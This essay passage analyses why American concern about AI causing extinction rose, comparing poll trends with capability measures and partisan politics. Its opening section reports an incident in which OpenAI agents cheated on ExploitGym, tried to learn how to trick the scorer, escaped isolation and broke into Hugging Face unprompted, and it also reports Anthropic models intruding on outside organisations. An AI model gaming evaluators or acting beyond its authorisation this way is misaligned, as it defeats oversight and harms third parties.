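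*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They gained nothing from this effort because OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating.

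OpenAI limited the inquiry to 7–13 July and excluded whether its safeguards were adequate. The investigators took no payment and did not verify OpenAI's report. Alarmed by the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own systems and admitted in late July that its models had broken into three outside organisations.

In the 2023 CAPTCHA test, GPT-4 failed even with researchers' help. In 2026, the agents managed to contact one another and attack an outside company, though nobody had told them to do either. Exaggerated retelling can't explain this difference, because it appears in the researchers' own accounts.

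Still, people embellished the new incident too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a viral account in which secret AI civilisations rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to the language but agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things".

### A careless test or a warning come true

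Sceptics think the incident reveals more about OpenAI than about AI. Security specialists quoted in Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, blame human error and poor isolation. One of them, Martin Boone, says the incident should never have happened. In a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews, Dawn Song, who helped develop ExploitGym, says its designers meant it to run in isolation with tightly restricted network access. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that people panicked because they uncritically accepted the industry's account of its own power.

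A related objection is that the agents were following instructions. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a journalist says the swarm "was doing what it was being told to do", which was to pass a test. She warns against attributing intentions to AI. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

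Some versions of the argument go beyond the evidence. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a conservative commentary on an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says OpenAI's engineers recognised that the model was exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene. OpenAI instead describes people who saw parts of the problem and failed to put them together. Townhall also plays down the 1,200 agents as one model run 1,200 times, which is nearly right, since Greenblatt attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to a second model. But this is hardly reassuring, because Hinton had described the same thing in 2023: copies of one model that share what each has learned.

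Singal replies that the warnings never depended on malice. He considers the Hugging Face attack a clear example of the paperclip maximizer problem with much lower stakes, because the agents pursued a task single-mindedly and broke the law along the way. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents were only following orders.

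Much of this disagreement is about whether to stress human error or the AI's capability. Human error let the agents out, and proper isolation would probably have prevented the attack. But capability also mattered, because a much weaker model would have done little damage even without proper isolation.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, changed her mind because of what she found. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says she had expected a handful of agents trying to steal answers. She now thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. A commenter suggested a simpler description, in which the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information helped. Cotra's estimate is a personal judgement that others could reasonably reject, but she reached it by examining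 transcripts, which is how warnings should arise according to the relayed version.

### What people can judge for themselves

Direct experience of AI can be falsely reassuring. In *It's Finally Happened*, the Guardian columnist Brockes (2026) describes trying ChatGPT after a New Yorker feature about Sam Altman worried her. She told it she was afraid of falling into a permanent underclass, and it replied that people's paths are more fluid than the term suggests. Brockes found the answer "quite sweet, really, wholly witless" and apparently harmless. She thinks the gap between her alarm at what she read and her experience of the product is itself a danger.

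Other people rely on experts more openly. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, is by a writer who grew up with warnings of nuclear war, nuclear winter and climate catastrophe, and was sceptical of the next one. He asked an AI system how AI could cause human extinction and found some of its ideas scarily plausible. He remains unconvinced but does not dismiss the danger, because "too many people smarter than me about this topic are very worried". Enikos' *Θα μας «σκοτώσει» η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek summary, reports that nearly 1,000 readers sent questions about AI to the New York Times. The newspaper's journalists answered that an AI acting outside human control remains hypothetical.

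People can judge some AI capabilities for themselves, such as whether a chatbot writes a decent letter or whether software has taken over part of their job. But the abilities that matter most for extinction, such as breaking into networks or coordinating with hundreds of other agents, do not come up in ordinary use. The public depends on intermediaries to learn about these, and many of them are the same journalists, podcasters and company employees who, on the stories view, are responsible for the fear. The capability view therefore holds only if these intermediaries are reasonably faithful, raising the alarm when something happens and quietening down when nothing does.

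### What would confirm or refute it

Each version of the view leads to a different prediction. If people respond to measured capability, extinction concern should rise steadily with test scores, including in months without a major release. If they respond to what they can use, concern should rise after new products reach the public, mostly among the people who try them, and a stronger model that a company doesn't release should make no difference. If they respond to insiders and incidents, a break-in at a real company should worry them more than a minor lapse in a laboratory, and concern should fall if the report of an incident turns out to be false.

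If concern kept rising for a year without any notable release, incident or change of mind among experts, that would count heavily against all three explanations. So would equal alarm after serious and trivial incidents. Expert warnings would also be much weaker evidence of what AI can do if researchers who work with the newest systems were no more worried than colleagues who only hear about them. That comparison would need care, because worried researchers may choose jobs in AI safety or leave the AI companies.

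The view would also fail if people stopped worrying while AI kept improving. People did talk less about extinction between 2023 and early 2026, as AI improved, but they may have kept worrying without mentioning it.

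## The view that distrust and politics drive the fear

People who blame stories and people who blame AI's progress both assume that anyone who tells pollsters they worry about AI ending humanity does fear that outcome. They disagree about why. The third view is that many of these people are mainly angry or uneasy about something more immediate, such as AI companies, data centres, lost jobs or the government's refusal to regulate, and that they express this when asked about extinction.

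In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, says his main concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks that run day and night. He also brings up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". If a pollster had asked him about extinction, his answer might have reflected the film, his worry about his job, or both.

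### What a poll answer expresses

*Expressive responding* means giving an answer more to show an attitude than to report a belief. A voter who dislikes the president may tell a pollster that the economy is collapsing while planning to buy a bigger house. The answer has no consequences for the respondent, so people can use it to support their own side or criticize the other. Researchers often test for expressive responding by paying people for correct answers, and partisan disagreements about facts then tend to shrink. This method doesn't work for extinction, because researchers couldn't pay people who predicted it correctly, and a question about how concerned someone feels has no correct answer.

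Poll answers about extinction do not appear to be careful estimates. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens how concerned they were about the human race ending from any cause, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 46 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66 percent about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end, so the figure for any cause should have been at least 66 percent. YouGov explains the gap by saying that people are more likely to express concern when a cause is named. If so, respondents may be reacting partly to the thing named.

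People also say extinction is likely without treating it as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. Of those voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25 percent thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2 percent did both, so most of the voters who ranked AI highly must have had some other reason. Expressive responding would produce this pattern, but so would resignation. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

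Distrust can also cause sincere fear. The safety of an advanced AI system depends partly on how careful its makers are, so someone who thinks a company cuts corners has a reason to think its products are more dangerous. This fear comes from the company's conduct rather than from a film or a test score, and it should fade if the company earns more trust. An answer meant only to express distrust might disappear much sooner, for example if the pollster first let people say what they thought of the company.

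### A split between liberals and conservatives

The best evidence that politics matters comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives fell from 45 to 44 percent.

YouGov asked several times in 2023 how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It surveyed 20,810 adults in early April, the 1,000 citizens a few days later and 1,989 adults on 20 November (YouGov, 2023). Overall concern was between 43 and 46 percent each time. The liberals' 19-point rise is too large to be a sampling accident. Even if the 2023 and 2026 polls had each included only 300 liberals, chance alone would seldom have moved the figure by more than about 8 points. The makeup of the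 two groups may have changed somewhat, however, since people who turn against technology companies may also start calling themselves liberal.

Pew Research Center found a similar split on a broader question, whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share who feel more concerned rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in June 2026 among liberal Democrats, while it fell 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew finished this survey about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have caused that split.

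This is hard to explain by capability alone, because liberals and conservatives lived through the same advances in AI. In YouGov's figures, concern rose 19 points among liberals and fell 1 point among conservatives. An equal response to progress can't account for the 20-point difference between those changes. Progress may still have raised concern in both groups. For example, it could have added 10 points in each, with politics adding another 9 among liberals and subtracting 11 among conservatives.

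Age explains little of the difference. Liberals tend to be younger than conservatives, and in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 to 55 percent between 2023 and 2026. But if people under 30 made up 30 percent of liberals and 10 percent of conservatives, their 13-point rise would raise the liberal figure by only 2.6 points more than the conservative one.

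A change of president better fits the timing of the shift in concern between the parties. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in all four of Pew's surveys from 2021 to 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The parties were almost level in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, and by 2026 Democrats were more concerned by 7 points. People may be more likely to think that nobody responsible is in charge of AI when their party is out of power. Trump has also opposed slowing AI development, and 67 percent of adults in the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times disapproved of his handling of the issue. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government was letting the companies "do whatever they want".

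CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes a similar divide, with most Democrats and independents doubtful and Republicans split. But Republican concern in Pew's surveys had already fallen 4 points by 2024, before Trump returned, and a single change of president is limited evidence that being out of power drives concern. If it does, the gap should reverse under a Democratic president who champions AI.

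### Who delivers the warning

Defenders of the capability view can reply that liberals and conservatives hear about the same progress from different people, or trust different ones.

The groups also differ in how they use AI. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of very liberal Americans had tried it, compared with 61 percent of very conservative ones, but only 18 percent of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28 percent of the very conservative. This does not obviously support the capability view. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63 percent of frequent users worried about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used it. If using AI caused the fear, the very conservative should have been the more worried group, because they use it more regularly.

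Tests of political messages give some direct evidence about trust. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script to show which passages they like. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The July script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

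For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the resulting message worked with both ideologies. The break-in also reminded people of *2001*, *Terminator* and some episodes of *Star Trek*, though the new script itself mentioned Hollywood.

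The summary names no sponsor and gives no group sizes, and focus groups cannot show how common a reaction is among the public. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules. It also made other changes between the rounds, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them, so the Hugging Face story may not fully explain the different results. Even so, the July result supports the reply about messengers, since the same warning from the same three men persuaded one side and not the other. The August result favours the capability view, because a real event seems to have persuaded people whom the executives could not. In July, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so support for regulating AI does not reliably indicate concern about extinction.

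### Data centres and company leaders

Data centres gave many Americans a local reason to dislike AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says opinion shifted from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local resistance. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it. By September, at least 71 percent of people in polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov opposed having a data centre near them, more than opposed having a nuclear plant.

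Lichtenberg thinks this anger prepared the public for warnings about extinction, but people oppose data centres mostly for reasons that don't require believing AI will kill everyone. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that 65 percent of adults in a March poll by Quinnipiac University opposed a data centre in their community, with 72 percent citing electricity costs and 64 percent citing water use.

Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo calls the two "distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing" and sees little difference between the parties on either. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about 60 percent of people supported limits on new data centres, regardless of party. If both parties share this resentment of data centres, it cannot by itself explain why extinction concern rose among liberals and not among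 conservatives. The backlash also came rather late, since Democrats' general concern about AI had already risen 5 points between Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys.

Yet Democrats have become more worried about several aspects of AI. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, while the Republican share slipped from 70 to 68 percent. In the Associated Press poll, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. More capable AI might explain new fears about jobs and extinction, but it would not directly explain fears about the environment. A general dislike of AI could explain all three, but each could also have a separate cause. To test Marshall's view, a pollster would have to check whether the same people who turned against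 data centres also became more worried about extinction.

The same caution applies to the figures on trust. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none, and that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The similarity of these percentages does not show that distrust and concern are linked. If they were unrelated, about 54 percent of people (0.74 × 0.73) would still report both. Distrust could explain the concern only if distrustful people were clearly more worried than the 24 percent who had at least some trust.

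Another answer in the Quinnipiac poll supports the distrust view more strongly. When asked which concerned them more, 52 percent of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Some of those who said AI might threaten human survival may therefore have been thinking of people using it to do harm rather than a machine escaping control. If so, it makes sense that their answer would depend on how much they trust the people in charge.

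### Why some polls show almost no party gap

YouGov's split seems to conflict with a Politico poll from September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and the gap was only about ten points after adding those who saw a significant or moderate risk. But the size of the gap varies a great deal with the question and with how pollsters group people, as these 2026 results show:

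| Source | Answer | Groups compared | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 2024 voters | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Parties | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | Parties | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll | AI development should pause | 2024 voters | 58% | 44% | 14 |
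| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals and conservatives | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | Parties | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

Comparing parties understates an ideological split because both parties include moderates, whose views in Pew's surveys have not changed significantly since 2023. Suppose half of Democrats are liberals, 61 percent of whom are concerned about extinction, and half are moderates, 50 percent of whom are concerned. Then 55.5 percent of Democrats would be concerned. If 70 percent of Republicans are conservatives, 44 percent of whom are concerned, and the rest are moderates with the same 50 percent rate, the Republican figure would be 45.8 percent. YouGov's 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives would then become a gap of about 10 points between the parties.

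The wording also matters, because YouGov asked how concerned people were, while Politico asked how large they thought the risk was. The gaps are also larger on whether AI should pause or is moving too fast, questions that are closer to the policies politicians are fighting over. So politics may affect what people want done about AI more than whether they think it could destroy humanity.

Politico's result also counts against the idea that liberals use questions about extinction mainly to protest against Trump. If they did, the most extreme answer should have been more common on the left than on the right, and it was not. Anger that both sides share, such as over electricity bills, could still have raised that answer's share equally on both sides.

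## What the polls measure and whether they follow capability

The size of the party gap and the overall level of fear both depend on the question. Since late 2022, polls have found that between 7 and 73 percent of people see AI as a threat to humanity's survival, with the highest figure coming from the Quinnipiac University Poll in September 2026. Much of that range comes from differences between the questions, so the only way to find a trend is to compare answers to the same question over time.

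### How the question changes the answer

Open questions give the lowest figures, because people have to think of AI by themselves. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and funders, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI or robots, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The other 91 percent may never have considered AI, or may have thought of three causes that seemed more likely, so they do not necessarily think it is safe.

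More people choose AI when they see it on a list. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 US citizens that August, 16 percent chose robots or AI when asked to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list of eleven. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent. A similar YouGov poll in Britain in 2023 found 17 percent for AI, nearly twice the share that named it unprompted a year later. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI themselves but find it plausible once they read it, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

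The limit of three picks also means that choosing one cause leaves fewer picks for the others. In the August 2025 poll, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats picked AI, the reverse of the party gap on extinction concern. This is probably because 56 percent of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. AI's share on such a list could therefore fall just because people had become more worried about war.

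When a pollster asks how concerned people are about each cause separately, people don't have to choose among them and the figures are much higher. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46 percent of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In YouGov's second poll that month, which asked about nine possible causes, 25 percent were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, though only 2 percent picked aliens from the list in 2025. One person in ten in the 2023 poll was concerned about all nine causes, which suggests that some people will express concern about almost anything a pollster mentions. This habit probably raises the figure for AI, but it can't explain all of it, because the figure for AI is well above the one for aliens.

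"Concerned" is also ambiguous, because it combines how likely people think something is with how bad it would be. Asking only about likelihood avoids this, but the results depend heavily on the answer options. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. In its own survey that month, Rethink Priorities estimated that 66 percent thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". Those shares add up to 110 percent, so they cannot both describe the same opinion.

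Rethink Priorities (2023) then changed its method in June and asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance of extinction. The average answer was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent and the most common answer was about 1 percent. Five answers of 1, 1, 15, 40 and 73 percent would produce the same three figures. A journalist could fairly report either that Americans see a one in four chance of extinction or that the most common view is that there is almost no chance. The change of format also mattered a great deal. In April two-thirds had chosen "not at all likely", but in June half the public gave a chance of 15 percent or more. Many people probably have no fixed number in mind and work one out when a pollster asks.

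The same people can seem alarmed or calm, depending on the question. In that June poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, but 68 percent worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

Earlier questions in a survey seem to matter less. YouGov's first poll in April 2023 asked about extinction just after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more fearful. After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov removed that question for the second poll. It also listed other causes of extinction and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was 46 percent again.

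A poll question that always exaggerates concern by 10 points gives the wrong level but can still measure the trend, because the exaggeration cancels out when one result is subtracted from another. The exaggeration distorts the trend only if it changes over time.

### Concern fell and then recovered

Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few that a pollster has repeated often enough to show a trend. It has asked the question at least seven times:

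| Dates | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The fall in concern about extinction after 2023 is too large to be chance. YouGov found 43 percent concerned in November 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports 36 percent a year later. People were therefore worrying less about extinction as well as talking about it less. AI improved over the same months, so concern would have risen if it depended on capability alone.

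Concern then recovered. YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37 to 43 percent between March and June 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) found 45 percent the following spring. That was no higher than in April 2023, even though the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen by more than 24 points with GPT-5 alone. The share who were very concerned also hardly changed, going from 19 percent in April 2023 to 18 percent in April 2026. More people were unsure in 2026, but among those who gave an opinion, concern still only went from 53 to 54 percent.

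These figures are hard to reconcile with the measured version of the capability view, on which concern should rise steadily with test scores, but they don't rule out every effect of capability. The series starts in April 2023, three weeks after GPT-4 came out and less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. Concern may have been much lower before ChatGPT and jumped before the first poll. There are also opposite trends among liberals and conservatives that don't show up in the average. AI progress could have raised concern while growing familiarity with chatbots lowered it.

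Comparing people by how much they say they know about AI may not separate these effects, because age could explain much of the difference in concern. In the late 2024 poll, according to MarketingProfs, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent overall. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 34 percent of adults under 30 said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5 percent of people aged 65 and over. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, younger adults were already twice as likely to be concerned about extinction, by 60 percent to 30.

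### General worry rose early

Pew Research Center's broader question, whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, goes back further. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023, then 51, 50 and 52 percent in the following three years. ChatGPT came out near the end of 2022, so the jump in 2023 fits the version of the capability view in which people respond to the AI they can see and use. The lack of change since then does not fit a continuing response to AI's progress.

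The line may be flat partly because of how Pew asks the question. People can answer that they are more concerned, more excited or equally both. Someone who chose "more concerned" in 2023 and is now terrified would give the same answer again. The trend can therefore show how many people have become worried, but not how strongly they feel.

Adults under 30 are an exception. Their rise in Pew's surveys came entirely after 2024, when the share who were more concerned dipped to 39 percent. It reached 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. Gallup (2026) found a similar pattern in the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good, which was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Neither question mentions extinction, and young people may be thinking mostly about work. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce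 the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026.

General dislike of AI and fear of extinction may still be connected. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025 and 47 percent in June. Concern about extinction rose over the same months, from 36 to 37 and then 43 percent. By spring 2026 both had levelled off, with 46 percent expecting negative effects. The distrust view predicts that the two will move together. But people who became more afraid of extinction would also expect worse effects on society, so the fear could be causing the dislike.

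### Awareness has kept rising

The trend in unprompted awareness differs from the trend in concern. The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants governments to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, has asked Americans the same open question since December 2022. Respondents list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. The Observatory counts respondents as aware if they list AI or something similar. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not.

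The share of people aware of existential risk ("xrisk") from AI was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in December 2025. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post published by the end of August 2026, gives the latest figure. Awareness had nearly tripled since April 2023, while the share who told YouGov they were concerned was about the same in April 2026 as three years earlier.

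Both trends can be real because the questions measure different things. In April 2023, 46 percent of Americans said they were concerned when YouGov asked about AI by name, but only 12 percent of the Observatory's respondents mentioned AI without being prompted. At least a third of the public may have worried about AI only when a pollster mentioned it. If some of these people now think of AI unprompted, awareness would rise while concern stayed the same. The increase would then reflect AI's salience more than the number of people who are afraid.

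Naming AI doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is. A person still counts as aware if they think all three events on their list are extremely improbable, or if they put AI third, after two dangers that worry them far more.

Awareness also predates ChatGPT. In a British poll taken before its release, YouGov compared support for government contingency plans against various threats with support in 2016. Support for plans against robots or AI had changed the most, from 27 percent in 2016. An upward trend may already have begun, and part of the later rise could be a continuation of it.

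### How much of the rise could be chance

The Observatory surveyed only 300 people each time, so a difference of three percentage points is nine people. The standard error estimates how much a survey result varies by chance, depending on who happens to answer. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 1.9 percentage points for a share of 12 percent and 2.1 points for 15 percent. The standard error of the difference between the two surveys is √(1.9² + 2.1²), or about 2.8 points.

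The rise from 12 to 15 percent is about one standard error, which is within the noise. If awareness had not changed, chance would still produce a difference of 3 points or more, up or down, more than a quarter of the time.

The rise from 24 to 34 percent is 2.7 times its standard error of 3.7 points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred times. By the same calculation, chance is equally unlikely to produce the rise from 15 to 24 percent. The first rise, from 7 to 12 percent, is borderline.

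The rise may also be speeding up, as the Existential Risk Observatory says in the full title of its post, but this is less certain. Awareness rose by 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025 and by 1.25 points a month afterwards. The difference is 0.8 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.1, so the true rate may not have changed. The Observatory accepts that it has too few surveys to be sure.

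A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance, but other errors could remain. The Observatory finds its respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and they are not a random sample of Americans. If more people who follow technology news joined the site after 2022, awareness would rise more in the surveys than among the public. Otto, who posted the December 2025 result for the Observatory, calls the method rough and says not everyone takes the questions seriously. He doesn't think the 24 percent means much alone, but he is confident that awareness is rising. That seems fair, since careless answers are unlikely to have become steadily more favourable to AI.

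### Comparing awareness with capability

If awareness rose in proportion to measured capability, each additional point on the ECI would add the same amount of awareness. The best ECI score was about 125.8 in April 2023, 127.6 in April 2024, 154.7 in December 2025 and 162.5 in August 2026. The table compares the increases between those dates with the increases in awareness. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent margins for sampling error.

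| Period | Rise in awareness, in percentage points | Rise in best ECI score | Awareness points per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023–April 2024 | 3 (−2.5 to 8.5) | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| April 2024–December 2025 | 9 (2.7 to 15.3) | 27.1 | 0.33 |
| December 2025–August 2026 | 10 (2.8 to 17.2) | 7.8 | 1.3 |

The last column varies about fivefold. The index rose most in the middle period, when awareness rose least per index point. In the final period the index rose less than a third as much, but awareness rose slightly more.

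The surveys are too small for this to be strong evidence against a fixed proportion. The first ratio is especially unreliable, because the rise in awareness could be zero and the rise in the index is tiny. If the April 2024 score were off by up to one point in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.8. A straight line on which awareness rises by about half a point for each ECI point comes within 3.5 points of all four survey results, and those differences are within the margin of error for a survey of 300 people.

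Even if the variation is real, there are three ways to defend the capability view. First, public awareness may lag behind capability, since people need time to try new systems or hear about them. Suppose that half the effect of each capability gain appears by the next survey and the other half by the one after. The middle period would then reflect half of its own 27.1-point gain and half of the previous period's 1.8, or about 14.5 points. The final period would reflect half of its own 7.8 and half of the middle period's 27.1, or about 17.5 points. Awareness would have risen by nearly the same amount per point of capability in both periods, 0.62 points in the middle one and 0.57 in the final one.

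But it is easy to find a lag that fits a few numbers after seeing them. This one also assumes that half of the effect took up to 20 months to appear in one period and up to 8 months in the next. A better test would be to fix the lag in advance and predict the next result. If the lag is right, awareness will rise by about 2 more points because of progress made before August 2026, even if AI has not improved since.

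The second defence is that people may respond when AI crosses a threshold rather than to each gain. Progress from writing mediocre essays to writing good ones might add many points to the index without frightening anybody, while a smaller gain that lets agents break into a company's servers could frighten millions. Awareness would then rise in jumps that don't match the size of the gains. This is plausible, but supporters of the capability view need to name the threshold beforehand to make it testable. Otherwise they can explain any jump by pointing to something AI had recently become able to do.

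The third is that the ECI may be the wrong measure of capability. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If that rate held throughout, awareness rose by about 1 point per doubling in the first period, 2 in the second and 5 in the third. The ratio still varies fivefold, but it is highest in the last period, whereas with the ECI it was highest in the first.

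Counting the time horizon in hours instead of doublings changes the result again. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows to about 3.6 times its length in eight months, so roughly 70 percent of the hours gained since April 2023 would have come in the final period, compared with about 20 percent of the points gained on the ECI. A supporter of the capability view could call those eight months either fairly slow or the fastest on record by choosing whichever measure fits the polls better. METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours makes the most recent figures especially uncertain.

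The choice would matter less if concern and awareness had moved together. YouGov's figures fell during 2024 and recovered in 2025, so no reasonable change of scale can make a steadily rising measure of capability match them.

### Why rising series seem to match

Across the last four surveys, the correlation between awareness and the best ECI score is 0.96. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. So 0.96 sounds like convincing evidence that AI's progress makes people think about extinction.

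However, the correlation between awareness and the date is also 0.96. Anything else that rose fairly steadily over those years would correlate with awareness too, probably including the number of people using chatbots and the amount of electricity used by data centres. The correlation with the ECI could therefore be spurious, and doesn't show that AI's progress made Americans more aware of it.

The problem is worse for awareness because there are only five surveys, and only four have a matching ECI score. Those four are not separate tests, since awareness in December 2025 built on the level it had reached in April 2024. Most of the independent evidence is in the three changes between them. The rises in awareness and in the ECI have a correlation of 0.58, but three pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about six times in ten by chance.

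More surveys would help mainly if they covered periods when the possible causes moved in different directions. AI capability hardly ever falls, since a weak new model does not make older ones worse, but news coverage, company scandals and political arguments can all become less frequent. A fall in fear is therefore more informative than another rise. YouGov recorded one such fall between late 2023 and late 2024, and something that declined or that reassured people must explain it.

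### What the dates rule out

Timing can rule out some causes even when correlation can't identify the right one. The Observatory's latest survey came before the resignation that drew so much attention in September 2026, so that event cannot explain the rise to 34 percent. The earlier rise from 15 to 24 percent was complete seven months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so something else had already brought AI to more people's minds.

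The survey came after the July incidents became public, so they may have contributed to the latest rise. But the previous survey was eight months earlier, in December. Since then, companies had also released stronger models, and opposition to data centres had grown quickly in February and March. Awareness might have reached 34 percent by June, or stayed at 24 percent until the middle of July. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that faster progress, the summer's incidents and heavy media attention all played a part. That is a reasonable guess, but choosing between the rival explanations requires separating these causes.

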